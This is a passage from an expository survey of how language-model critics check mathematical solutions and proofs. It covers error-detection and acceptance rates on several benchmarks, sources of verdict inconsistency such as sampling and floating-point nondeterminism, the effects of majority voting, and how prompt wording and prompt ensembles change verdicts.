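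Models can also check solutions poorly when the mathematics is easy. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports results for four models that checked each solution in the grade-school part of *ProcessBench* in one pass. Depending on the model, they detected 46% to 81% of errors and accepted 79% to 98% of sound solutions. The model that found the most errors also rejected the largest share of sound solutions, and the model that found the fewest errors rejected the smallest share.

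*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows a similar contrast in verdicts on whole proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Excessive strictness accounted for 98.9% of GPT-5.5's wrong rejections. Critics in 2025 usually erred by accepting too much, but frontier models now also err by being too strict.

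Research mathematics is harder still. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests critics on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5, prompted to read each proof and list its errors, found 54% of them, and 76% of its objections matched a point the referees had raised. These scores depend partly on GPT-5.5's own judgment, because it also merged the referees' reports into the list of 24 errors and decided which objections matched. A second test used 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight readings of each paper.

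Evidence from outside mathematics is scarcer and less encouraging. Wang, Singh and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 on DeltaBench, a collection of reasoning traces in science, coding and general reasoning. Its balanced F1 was 58.4, about 15 points below its score on Hard2Verify. The two benchmarks differ in more than subject, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the move away from mathematics. The modest scores in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues also suggest that critics do worse outside mathematics.

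### When wrong steps are rare

On Hard2Verify, 42% of the steps are wrong. A strong reasoner working on ordinary problems makes far fewer errors, and this changes what a critic's flags are worth. Take a solution of 20 steps, one of them wrong, and a critic that detects 80% of wrong steps and accepts 90% of right ones. Suppose that its verdicts are independent of each other. On average it raises

- 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 flags on the wrong step
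- 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 flags on right steps

Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones. In a 20-step solution with one wrong step, it raises 2.7 flags on average, of which 0.8, or 30%, are right. With Hard2Verify's mix of steps, 85% of the same critic's flags would be right. A 20-step solution with no wrong steps gets no flags only 12% of the time (0.9^20). The critic's balanced accuracy is 85% on steps, but if one flag is enough to fail a solution, it falls to about 55% on whole solutions, because the critic rejects nearly all of them.

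Better detection would barely help. A critic that caught every wrong step but still accepted only 90% of right ones would raise 2.9 flags, of which 34% would be right. Acceptance has to improve, as the table shows for a critic whose detection rate stays at 80%:

| Acceptance rate | False flags with one wrong step in 20 | Share of flags that are right | Flawless 20-step solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
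| 90% | 1.9 | 30% | 12% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 46% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.19 | 81% | 82% |

Real verdicts are not independent, and the Hard2Verify results suggest how much this matters. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of right steps. If its false alarms were independent, a sound solution of average length (9.3 steps) would pass about 58% of the time, but 85.7% of sound solutions passed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation gives 31%, while the actual pass rate was 81%. False alarms evidently cluster, perhaps on right steps in solutions that also contain an error. The 12% above is therefore too low for critics like these. However, the expected 1.9 false flags do not depend on independence, and neither does the conclusion that most flags are wrong when errors are rare.

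Long traces make the problem worse. In another experiment, Wang, Singh and colleagues ran a panel of critics on 1,920 solutions to recent competition problems, averaging 154 steps each. The panel flagged something beyond a trivial defect in 97% of the solutions with wrong answers and 33% of those with right answers. Some of the flags in solutions with right answers must point to real but harmless mistakes, but we can't tell how many without human labels.

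### Why critics miss errors

One plausible cause is that the critic could not have solved the problem itself. Pandit and colleagues found that the ranking of critics on Hard2Verify roughly followed their ability to solve very hard problems, and that the weakest solvers accepted nearly everything. They cautiously suggest that a critic may need some level of solving ability to check solutions. The hesitant annotators of *ProcessBench* showed that human experts have a similar difficulty.

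A correlation across models does not show that solving ability is enough to make a good critic, and several results show that it is not. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* cites Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 IMO but was only 50% accurate when grading IMO proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, the most common fault in GPT-5.5's own failed proofs was a wrong overall strategy, at 43.6%. But only 9.8% of the invalid proofs it accepted as a critic had strategic errors, and many of the rest had errors of reasoning and structure that it seldom made itself.

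Wang, Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a critic's accuracy also depends on how it reads a proof. Their system splits a proof into single inferences, each with the assumptions available at that point and the goal still to be proved, and then checks some of them in the proof language Lean. In a version without the Lean checks, Qwen3.5-9B reviewed the inferences in ordinary language, and its exact accuracy on the olympiad proofs rose from 53.7% to 71.1%, almost matching GPT-5.4 reading the same proofs directly. Evidently the small model could recognise many errors that it had missed when it judged the whole proof in one pass. GPT-5.4 gained only about one point from the same treatment, so something else must limit stronger models.

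Another cause is that critics accept general claims that a solution has proved only for a special case. Pandit and colleagues examined by hand the mistakes of one critic, Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, and two of those mistakes show this pattern. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agree at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, and did not mention the generalisation in the first.

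Mistakes like these are easy to overlook because each sentence may look reasonable even when one passage relies on something another did not prove. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a solution to an IMO problem which first shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as proof that all the nonzero members have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} is a counterexample. The critic found the error when it was shown the lemma and the exact statement it relied on, without the rest of the solution.

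Critics sometimes miss simple errors. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* examines mistakes that Qwen3-8B made as a critic on *ProcessBench*. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the result is x + 59. The critic repeated the faulty step in its rationale without recalculating it, and accepted it. On another problem, it raised a false alarm by treating the choice of which side of a rectangle to call the length as a reasoning error, when it was only a matter of presentation. The paper argues that the model already leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes its rationale, so the rationale is mostly a justification of that verdict.

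To test this, the researchers shifted the model's internal activations just before each paragraph of its critique. Shifting them in one direction made the critic stricter, and shifting them in the other made it more lenient. When applied uniformly, the stricter shift raised detection and lowered acceptance. Critics therefore differ partly in how readily they object. A strict critic and a lenient one may be equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones, and instructing a critic to be strict may only replace missed errors with false objections.

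*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) attributes missed errors in new research to models' lack of background in the specific field and to false proofs that sound formal enough to be convincing. Its checking procedure treats a step as unproven until the model has worked out a justification for it, and makes the model re-examine every flaw it reports to guard against pedantic rejections.

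### Whether critics can tell which steps matter

A critic may correctly judge that a step is sound without knowing whether it contributed to the answer. This matters if the aim is to credit the steps that did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* whether language models can identify those steps by reading the reasoning.

They needed a measure of importance that did not depend on anyone's opinion. At each point in a solution, they had the reasoner continue from there 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original solution. That share estimates the value V of the point. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is the change in value that it brings:

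advantage = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it raised or lowered the value by more than 0.1. Because estimates from 50 samples are noisy, they looked for lasting shifts in the value over a solution instead of testing each step in isolation.

The measure can distinguish steps that read much alike, as two steps from one geometry solution show. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and decided to check again, and the value did not change. In the second, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. This uncovered a wrong sign, and the value rose from about 52% to about 94%.

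The main test used solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to problems from six mathematical test sets. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential. Four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, rated the advantage of every step from −1 to 1. The judges were scored on how well their ratings ranked consequential steps above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one. Because the labels are themselves estimates, even a perfect judge would score below 1, and Du and colleagues put the practical ceiling at roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Larger judges did better, but the best, Qwen3.6-27B, still scored only a ninth of the ceiling on the main test problems and a sixth of it on a separate competition set.

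Du and colleagues then trained the same four models for the task. On the main test problems, the trained critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right answers. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the small reasoner's mistake was often in the step that gave the answer, and a critic can learn to pick that step without understanding the solution. Size made little difference after training, with the 1.7-billion-parameter critic about as good as the 27-billion one. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the text of a correct solution contains little information about which of its steps were decisive.

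A step's importance in this sense is separate from its soundness. A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero, because the reasoner would have produced it, or an equivalent step, in almost any continuation. These results therefore count against using a critic's approval of a step to measure how much the step contributed to a right answer, but they do not show that critics are bad at finding wrong steps. The judges were also far from the strongest models available in 2026.

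## Why the same critic gives different verdicts on the same step

A critic that detects 70% of errors might catch the same seven out of ten every time it runs, or it might catch each error on 70% of runs. A benchmark that runs the critic once gives the same score in both cases, but repeating the check helps only in the second, where the misses change from run to run.

### Sampling, early turns and borderline steps

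A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, then normally draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1 have probabilities of 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

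Each token the critic samples depends on the tokens before it, so one early token can determine the verdict. In the critique of the cosine solution, the critic found the false identity after writing "is that correct?" and testing the formula at 30°. If it did this on 60% of runs, and flagged the step 95% of the time after testing but only 5% of the time when it read on without testing, its chance of flagging the step would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The verdict would then look almost like a coin toss across runs, even though it would be nearly certain within a single run once the critic had either tested the formula or passed over it.

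Verdicts vary most on borderline steps. If a critic flags a step with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% when p is 0.95 and peaks at 50% when p is 0.5. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) applies this formula to models that judge other models for leaderboards. The annotators of *ProcessBench* also disagreed on some borderline steps, so a critic's inconsistent verdicts on them may reflect real ambiguity about what counts as an error.

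### Why temperature zero does not end the variation

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt ought to produce the same text every time. It often doesn't, because computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that this format can store is about 1.0078, so anything in between has to go up or down:

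- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

The order of additions changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Fast software picks the order to suit the size of the computation, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers in a batch than on its own (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation mainly to changing server load, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). A customer of a hosted model usually cannot control this.

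These differences matter only where two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, and the two texts diverged from that word on. In bfloat16, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. With 32-bit arithmetic, the deviation was zero. Two models that do not write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems even in bfloat16, presumably because short answers contain fewer near-ties.

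Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the 16-bit number format, and the output changed for between 49% and 100% of prompts. Neither study tested critics, but a critic that reasons at length generates text the same way and should be susceptible to the same effect.

Running a model locally can often avoid the problem. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical agents, three of four local models stopped varying at temperature zero, while a hosted model still varied slightly.

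Even when greedy decoding is repeatable, it may not give the verdict that the critic reaches most often when sampled. Suppose a critic can open its comment on a step in three ways. One opening has a probability of 40% and leads it to accept the step. The other two have a probability of 30% each and lead it to flag the step. Greedy decoding accepts the step every time, although 60% of sampled runs would flag it.

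### How often repeated runs disagree

Most studies that run a critic repeatedly on the same input test its judgments of whole answers, often on matters of taste, so their figures give only a rough idea of how much its verdicts on a step of mathematics would vary.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. One task was to say whether a summary was consistent with its source article, and another was to pick the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

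| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-32B was the most consistent of the three judges, but it gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched sampling off and concluded that this made the judges less accurate. The evidence for this is weak, because balanced accuracy on the summaries fell by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no more than the standard deviation between single runs.

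*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer items and far more repeats. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers to the same question 50 times, for 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on that question. The instability was concentrated in 15 of the questions, where the average was 23.6%. On the other 14 it was 2.9%.

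At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining instability to numerical effects, but the order of the two answers also varied at random between runs. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its verdict when the order changed, even if its arithmetic never varied, so part of the measured instability is probably position bias. The answers were also closely matched, which makes the test harder than most.

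Newer judges appear steadier, though the tasks differ, so the results can't be compared directly. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each scored 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions three times at temperature zero. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The judge in *LiveK12Bench* (2026) is closer to a step critic because it grades the working in school-exam solutions. Three runs on 200 solutions at temperature 0.6 agreed more than 91% of the time.

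Measurements on single steps are much rarer. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had Qwen3-32B check solutions by a smaller model 16 times each and took a majority vote on each step. To test the labels, they judged 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. A single run matched their judgments on 76% of steps, and the majority vote matched them on 89%. Much of the critic's error on these steps was therefore noise. How much more error a vote could have removed depends on how the errors are spread.

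### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

Let p be the chance that one run catches a particular error, and suppose that runs are independent. A vote of nine runs catches the error if at least five of them do, which has the probability

P = Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) p^k (1 − p)^(9−k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of nine. The same sum with other limits gives the results for 3 and 25 votes:

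| One run | 3 votes | 9 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the critic's more common verdict on a step even more common, whether or not that verdict is right. With enough votes, the critic almost always catches the errors it usually catches on a single run, but it also almost always misses those it usually misses. Voting has the same effect on false alarms. With nine votes, a sound step that the critic flags on 30% of single runs is flagged only 10% of the time, but one that it flags on 60% of runs is flagged 73% of the time.

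It follows that the average detection rate does not predict what a vote will do. These three imaginary critics all detect 70% of errors on a single run:

| How the critic's chances are spread over wrong steps | Detection after 9 votes | Three runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every step | 90% | 37% |
| 100% on half of the steps, 40% on the other half | 63% | 64% |
| 100% on seven steps in ten, 0% on the rest | 70% | 100% |

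The critic with the least repeatable verdicts gains the most from majority voting. The middle critic gets worse, because the vote discards errors it caught in only a minority of runs. The last critic performs the same but uses nine times the compute.

If Qwen3-32B had the same 76% chance of agreeing with the human label on every step, independently on each run, a vote over 16 runs would agree on about 99% of steps. Rahman and colleagues measured 89%, which implies that on roughly one step in ten, either the model was wrong on most runs or the human label was debatable. Their figure combines sound and faulty steps, so it doesn't show whether voting improved the detection of faulty steps, the acceptance of sound ones, or both.

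The shortfall is larger in *Rating Roulette*. Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 79.4% on the summaries in a single run. If its errors had been independent across runs, a majority vote of three runs would have reached about 89%. The vote actually reached 80.6%, so the model evidently repeated most of its mistakes on every run.

Yagubyan found that it took 11 votes, on average over the questions, to reproduce a judge's own 50-run verdict 95% of the time. For the unstable half of the questions, 50 votes were not enough. These figures measure how many votes a verdict needs to become stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong.

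Votes from different models should share fewer errors than repeated votes from one model. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the best single judge picked a correct answer for 90.2% of the problems in a competition set, and five different judges together did so for 93.4%.

### The ProcessBench results with and without voting

*ProcessBench* reports its open models twice, once with greedy decoding and once with the most common answer from eight sampled runs. These are the results for seven of the 17 models on MATH, with the greedy figure first in each pair:

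| Model | Detection | Acceptance | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 58.6% → 78.1% | 54.2% → 79.3% | 56.3 → 78.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.4% → 43.3% | 93.1% → 94.6% | 54.4 → 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.3% → 46.3% | 91.9% → 93.1% | 60.7 → 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.7% → 35.4% | 53.9% → 75.6% | 44.4 → 48.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 21.9% → 13.0% | 72.2% → 93.3% | 33.6 → 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6% → 41.9% | 7.9% → 2.7% | 11.8 → 5.1 |
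| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.2% → 3.4% | 25.6% → 98.3% | 0.3 → 6.5 |

Balanced F1 rose for 14 of the 17 models, but the median change was only 3.7 points. QwQ-32B-Preview gained far more than any other model, with detection up 19.5 points and acceptance up 25.1. One would expect this of a critic that is usually right but often makes mistakes.

Voting removed most of Llama-3-70B's false alarms but also many of its correct detections, as the calculation predicts for a critic that leans towards accepting. The answer format probably increased the loss of correct detections. In the first-error task, a run that accepts a solution always returns −1, while runs that object can name different steps. If three of eight runs return −1, two name step 2, two name step 3 and one names step 4, the most common answer is −1, although five of the eight runs found something wrong. A separate yes-or-no vote on each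 step avoids this particular problem.

Llama-3.1-8B leaned the other way. It rejected nearly all sound solutions in the greedy run, and after voting it rejected even more of them.

The comparison is seriously weakened because it changes the decoding as well as the number of votes. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's greedy run, many outputs probably contained no usable answer. The model accepted only a quarter of the sound solutions, yet it found the first error just 0.2% of the time, and a critic that objected to three quarters of all solutions would do far better than that by luck. Eight samples gave it eight chances to produce a usable answer. Some of QwQ-32B-Preview's gain may have a similar cause, since greedy decoding can leave a model that writes long reasoning stuck repeating itself. A fair test would compare eight sampled votes with one sampled run, but the benchmark's tables do not include that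 run.

### More votes or longer thinking

Pandit and colleagues varied the number of votes when using gpt-oss-20B, an open model, to critique their olympiad-level solutions. They sampled 32 critiques of each solution with the model at the lowest of its three settings for how much reasoning it writes. They then drew between 4 and 16 of these critiques at random and took a majority vote on each step, repeating the draw ten times for each number of votes. Balanced F1 on steps barely differed from that of a single critique.

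More reasoning within one critique helped much more:

| Critic | Balanced F1 on steps, low effort | Balanced F1 on steps, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |

GPT-5 also improved, by 12.3% of its low-effort score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a solution is a sequential task, so spending time on each step helps more than making several rushed judgments. The voting calculation supports this. If a hurried critic misses a gap in a proof on nearly every run, voting can't help much because almost none of the verdicts are correct, while longer reasoning can raise the chance of catching the gap on each run. A flat score could also mean that a rise in acceptance offset a fall in detection, as happened in part with Llama-3-70B.

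Voting had looked much more useful in the step labels of Rahman and colleagues, whose solutions came from a 14-billion-parameter model working on problems of mixed difficulty. The olympiad solutions came from frontier models. Weak solutions probably contain more errors that a critic can see but occasionally overlooks, which are the errors that voting recovers.

Longer reasoning may also make verdicts less repeatable, because it gives an early difference between runs more room to change the outcome. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model judged 400 proposed code changes five times each against fixed criteria. Its verdicts varied less with reasoning switched off than at medium effort. The study did not compare the accuracy of the two settings, so the more consistent one may not have been more accurate.

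Tiwari (2026) measured both repeatability and accuracy in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Two small local models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. The people agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

| Judge | Same score on all three runs | Correlation with human scores | Average over-scoring |
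|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B repeated its own scores more often than Qwen2.5-7B but judged less accurately. On the mathematics questions, its scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.026), compared with 0.506 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both are weak models scoring whole answers, so the figures don't carry over to a frontier critic of single steps. But voting can't correct errors that repeat this way, because averaging three nearly identical scores barely changes an error of 23 points.

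## How wording, output format and explanation change the verdict

A critic is inconsistent when its verdict depends on things that should not matter. Researchers test for this by giving the same critic the same solution with different prompt wording or a different answer format, because repeated runs of one prompt cannot reveal it.

Some changes in wording should change the verdict, because they change what counts as a wrong step. Comparing each prompt's verdicts with the same human grades shows which wording comes closest to the standard the user wants.

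### Six models and three grading prompts

In April 2026, Naik and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested six models as judges of competition-level proofs. Two were frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested at low and high reasoning effort. The other four were smaller open models, gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. Language models wrote the proofs, and human experts graded them. Where the experts used a scale of 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The judges saw no reference solution and gave one verdict on each whole proof.

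Each critic judged the proofs three times with each of three prompts. The IMOBench prompt contains little guidance beyond the question of whether the solution is logically sound and reaches the right answer. The GIMO prompt requires a strict check of every step, and the ProofBench7pt prompt includes a scheme for awarding points.

Balanced accuracy, averaged over prompts and collections, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The models differed more in self-consistency, where the smaller ones scored up to about 25% lower. Higher reasoning effort made every model more self-consistent. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, by contrast, the verdicts of a judge of code changes varied more when it reasoned.

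The prompt affected the accuracy of all six models, and the GIMO prompt lowered it the most. It reduced the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3%, more than twice the gap between the best and worst averages. Under GIMO, the models rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic working step by step may miss the overall structure of a proof, since a claim can look unjustified until a later paragraph gives the reason.

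The same prompt had a better effect on a more lenient critic. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, on 204 proofs, most of them incorrect, and took the majority of five verdicts on each. With a general prompt adapted from *ProcessBench*, the model accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With GIMO, the figures were 87.1% and 57.6%, so the model accepted about a seventh as many flawed proofs.

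A possible explanation for both results is that Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted nearly everything unless told to be strict, while GPT-5.2 was already demanding and became too demanding when told to be strict. If that is right, no wording is best for every critic, and a prompt that works well with one model may need changing when a newer model replaces it.

### Repeating an error and silently repairing it

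The smaller models in the Pennsylvania study did worse than the frontier models mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3% on average. The rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1%. Naik and colleagues read the critiques behind these mistakes and found two common failures.

A critic can repeat a flawed argument and endorse it. One proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and gpt-oss-120B accepted the combination without examining it further. (A simple mistake of this type is to subtract one inequality from another, since a < b and c < d do not imply a − c < b − d.) The model caught the error when a different prompt, Logic Chain Verifier, told it to identify the premises of each claim and check whether the conclusion followed from them.

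In the other failure, the critic supplies a necessary justification that the proof leaves out, then passes the proof without mentioning the gap. Being good at mathematics doesn't prevent this, since a better solver can fill more gaps.

The Proof Repair prompt uses this habit to find errors. It tells the critic to act as an editor and work out, for each step, what would have to change if the step were wrong. If the critic can name a specific change that the proof needs, it must mark the proof incorrect. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120B detected an incomplete case analysis that it had previously completed for the author. Another prompt, Strict Grader, is meant to suppress the habit with the instruction "Do not fill in gaps yourself."

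Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, a programming agent, write and revise these prompts so that at least one would lead gpt-oss-120B to the actual error in as many of 140 flawed proofs as possible. The human grades did not include the locations of the errors, so GPT-5 Mini described the errors using a correct proof and the marking scheme. The researchers checked 15 of its descriptions by hand.

The search produced 12 prompts, which together found all but three of the 140 errors (all but five, according to the paper's introduction). No single prompt found nearly as many, and the strictest, Extreme Skeptic, found 108. Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier, which looks for counterexamples to each stated lemma, gave opposite verdicts on 51% of the problems.

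Finding an error with at least one of 12 prompts is much easier than judging a proof correctly. False alarms accumulate over prompts as they do over steps. If each prompt independently rejected 10% of sound proofs, at least one of the 12 would reject a sound proof 72% of the time. The worst of the real prompts rejected 37.3% of correct proofs. The search showed that a small model can recognise most of these errors when a prompt directs it to look in the right way, but separating flawed proofs from sound ones required a further step.

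### Twelve calls and eight votes

Naik and colleagues then ran a second search for the combination of prompts and voting rule with the best balanced accuracy on 200 proofs (the 140 flawed ones and 60 correct ones). After 30 rounds, they compared the leading candidates on another 400 proofs and kept the best.

The winning ensemble makes 12 calls to the same model with eight different prompts. A general grading prompt runs five times. Seven specialised prompts run once each:

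| Prompt | What the critic must do |
|---|---|
| Per-Step Grading | Find the first step that is wrong or critically unjustified |
| Skeptical Grading | Try hard to find a serious flaw, but ignore trivial gaps |
| Entailment Analysis | Compare what the proof establishes with what the problem asks |
| Per-Claim Analysis | List every claim and decide whether any doubtful one is fatal |
| Theorem Usage Analysis | Check that the proof meets the conditions of each theorem it uses |
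| Topic-Specific Grading 1 | Apply a different level of strictness to each branch of mathematics |
| Topic-Specific Grading 2 | Check completeness, especially in number theory and combinatorics |

Proof Repair is not among them. Several of the final prompts tell the critic what to overlook, which the error-hunting prompts rarely did.

The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls judge it correct, so five rejections are enough to fail it. If all five runs of the general prompt reject a proof, it therefore fails regardless of the specialised prompts. If all five accept it, at least three specialised prompts must also accept it for the proof to pass.

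The ensemble raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and self-consistency by up to 15.9% over each open model's best single prompt. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, a slightly larger gain than the stated maximum, and its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. With the ensemble, it exceeded both frontier models in balanced accuracy on ProofBench. The prompts had been tuned on gpt-oss-120B with proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so the gain on a different model and collection is good evidence that they generalise.

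A gap remained elsewhere. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted only 5%.

Extra computation explains only part of the ensemble's improvement. When Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times, with the best-performing voting threshold, it was still less accurate and less self-consistent than the ensemble. Repeated runs shared too many mistakes, as the voting calculation would predict. On uncertain proofs, the number of votes also stayed close to the threshold, so the verdict could still flip. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt did no better than the ordinary prompt.

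Using a variety of judges does not always help. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different judges to pick the best of eight proofs, and the average generally did no better than the best judge alone. Their task was different, though, and unlike the Pennsylvania team, they had not searched for judges that complemented each other.

### Whether critics need retraining

Naik and colleagues conclude that small models have the mathematical ability to check these proofs, but that ordinary prompts don't reliably bring it out. This weakens the case for retraining critics, because new instructions removed much of the gap between small models and frontier models. The instructions would have helped little if the errors came from a lack of ability.

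The ensemble still relied on some of what retraining requires. The search used hundreds of human-graded proofs, a strong agent to write the prompts, and error descriptions from a model that had seen correct solutions. This work is done once, but the 12 calls are repeated for every proof, which takes a lot of compute if the critic has to score every attempt during a training run. The final ensemble also gives a verdict only on the whole proof. Naik and colleagues did not test whether it identifies the right step when it rejects one.

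Training can make a critic less sensitive to its prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on about 3,000 proofs with human verdicts, rewarding it when its own verdict matched. They trained one version with GIMO and one with a more balanced prompt called OPC. They then tested both on the 204 proofs and on solutions to 19 competition problems with numerical answers, half of them right and half wrong. The last column follows from the published figures:

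| Critic | Correct proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct | Right-answer solutions accepted | Wrong-answer solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC, untrained | 100.0% | 22.9% | 67% | 56% |
| GIMO, untrained | 87.1% | 57.6% | 16% | 92% |
| OPC, trained | 94.6% | 54.0% | 17% | 90% |
| GIMO, trained | 95.8% | 49.7% | 23% | 88% |

On the proofs, training brought the two prompts' results close together and made the OPC version far better at rejecting flawed proofs. On the numerical problems, training mostly made the OPC version stricter, and its balanced accuracy fell from about 62% to 53%. Some of the rejected solutions, however, may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning, in which case rejecting them was correct. The strict GIMO wording had produced nearly the same pattern of results without training.

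Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training taught the critic to recognise the style of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, and improved its calibration, but did not make it better at the mathematics. To see whether the dataset used to train the critic allows such shortcuts, they tried a rule that ignores the argument on the test portion. The rule rejects any proof if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections. A critic trained on these labels could therefore learn to rely on punctuation, even if its verdicts became less sensitive to the prompt.

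### Asking for the first error or for a verdict on every step

The form of the requested answer can matter as much as the instructions. Pandit and colleagues looked for the first error in each of Hard2Verify's solutions in two ways: they asked for it directly, and they took the first "no" in their yes/no list. A consistent critic would score about the same either way.

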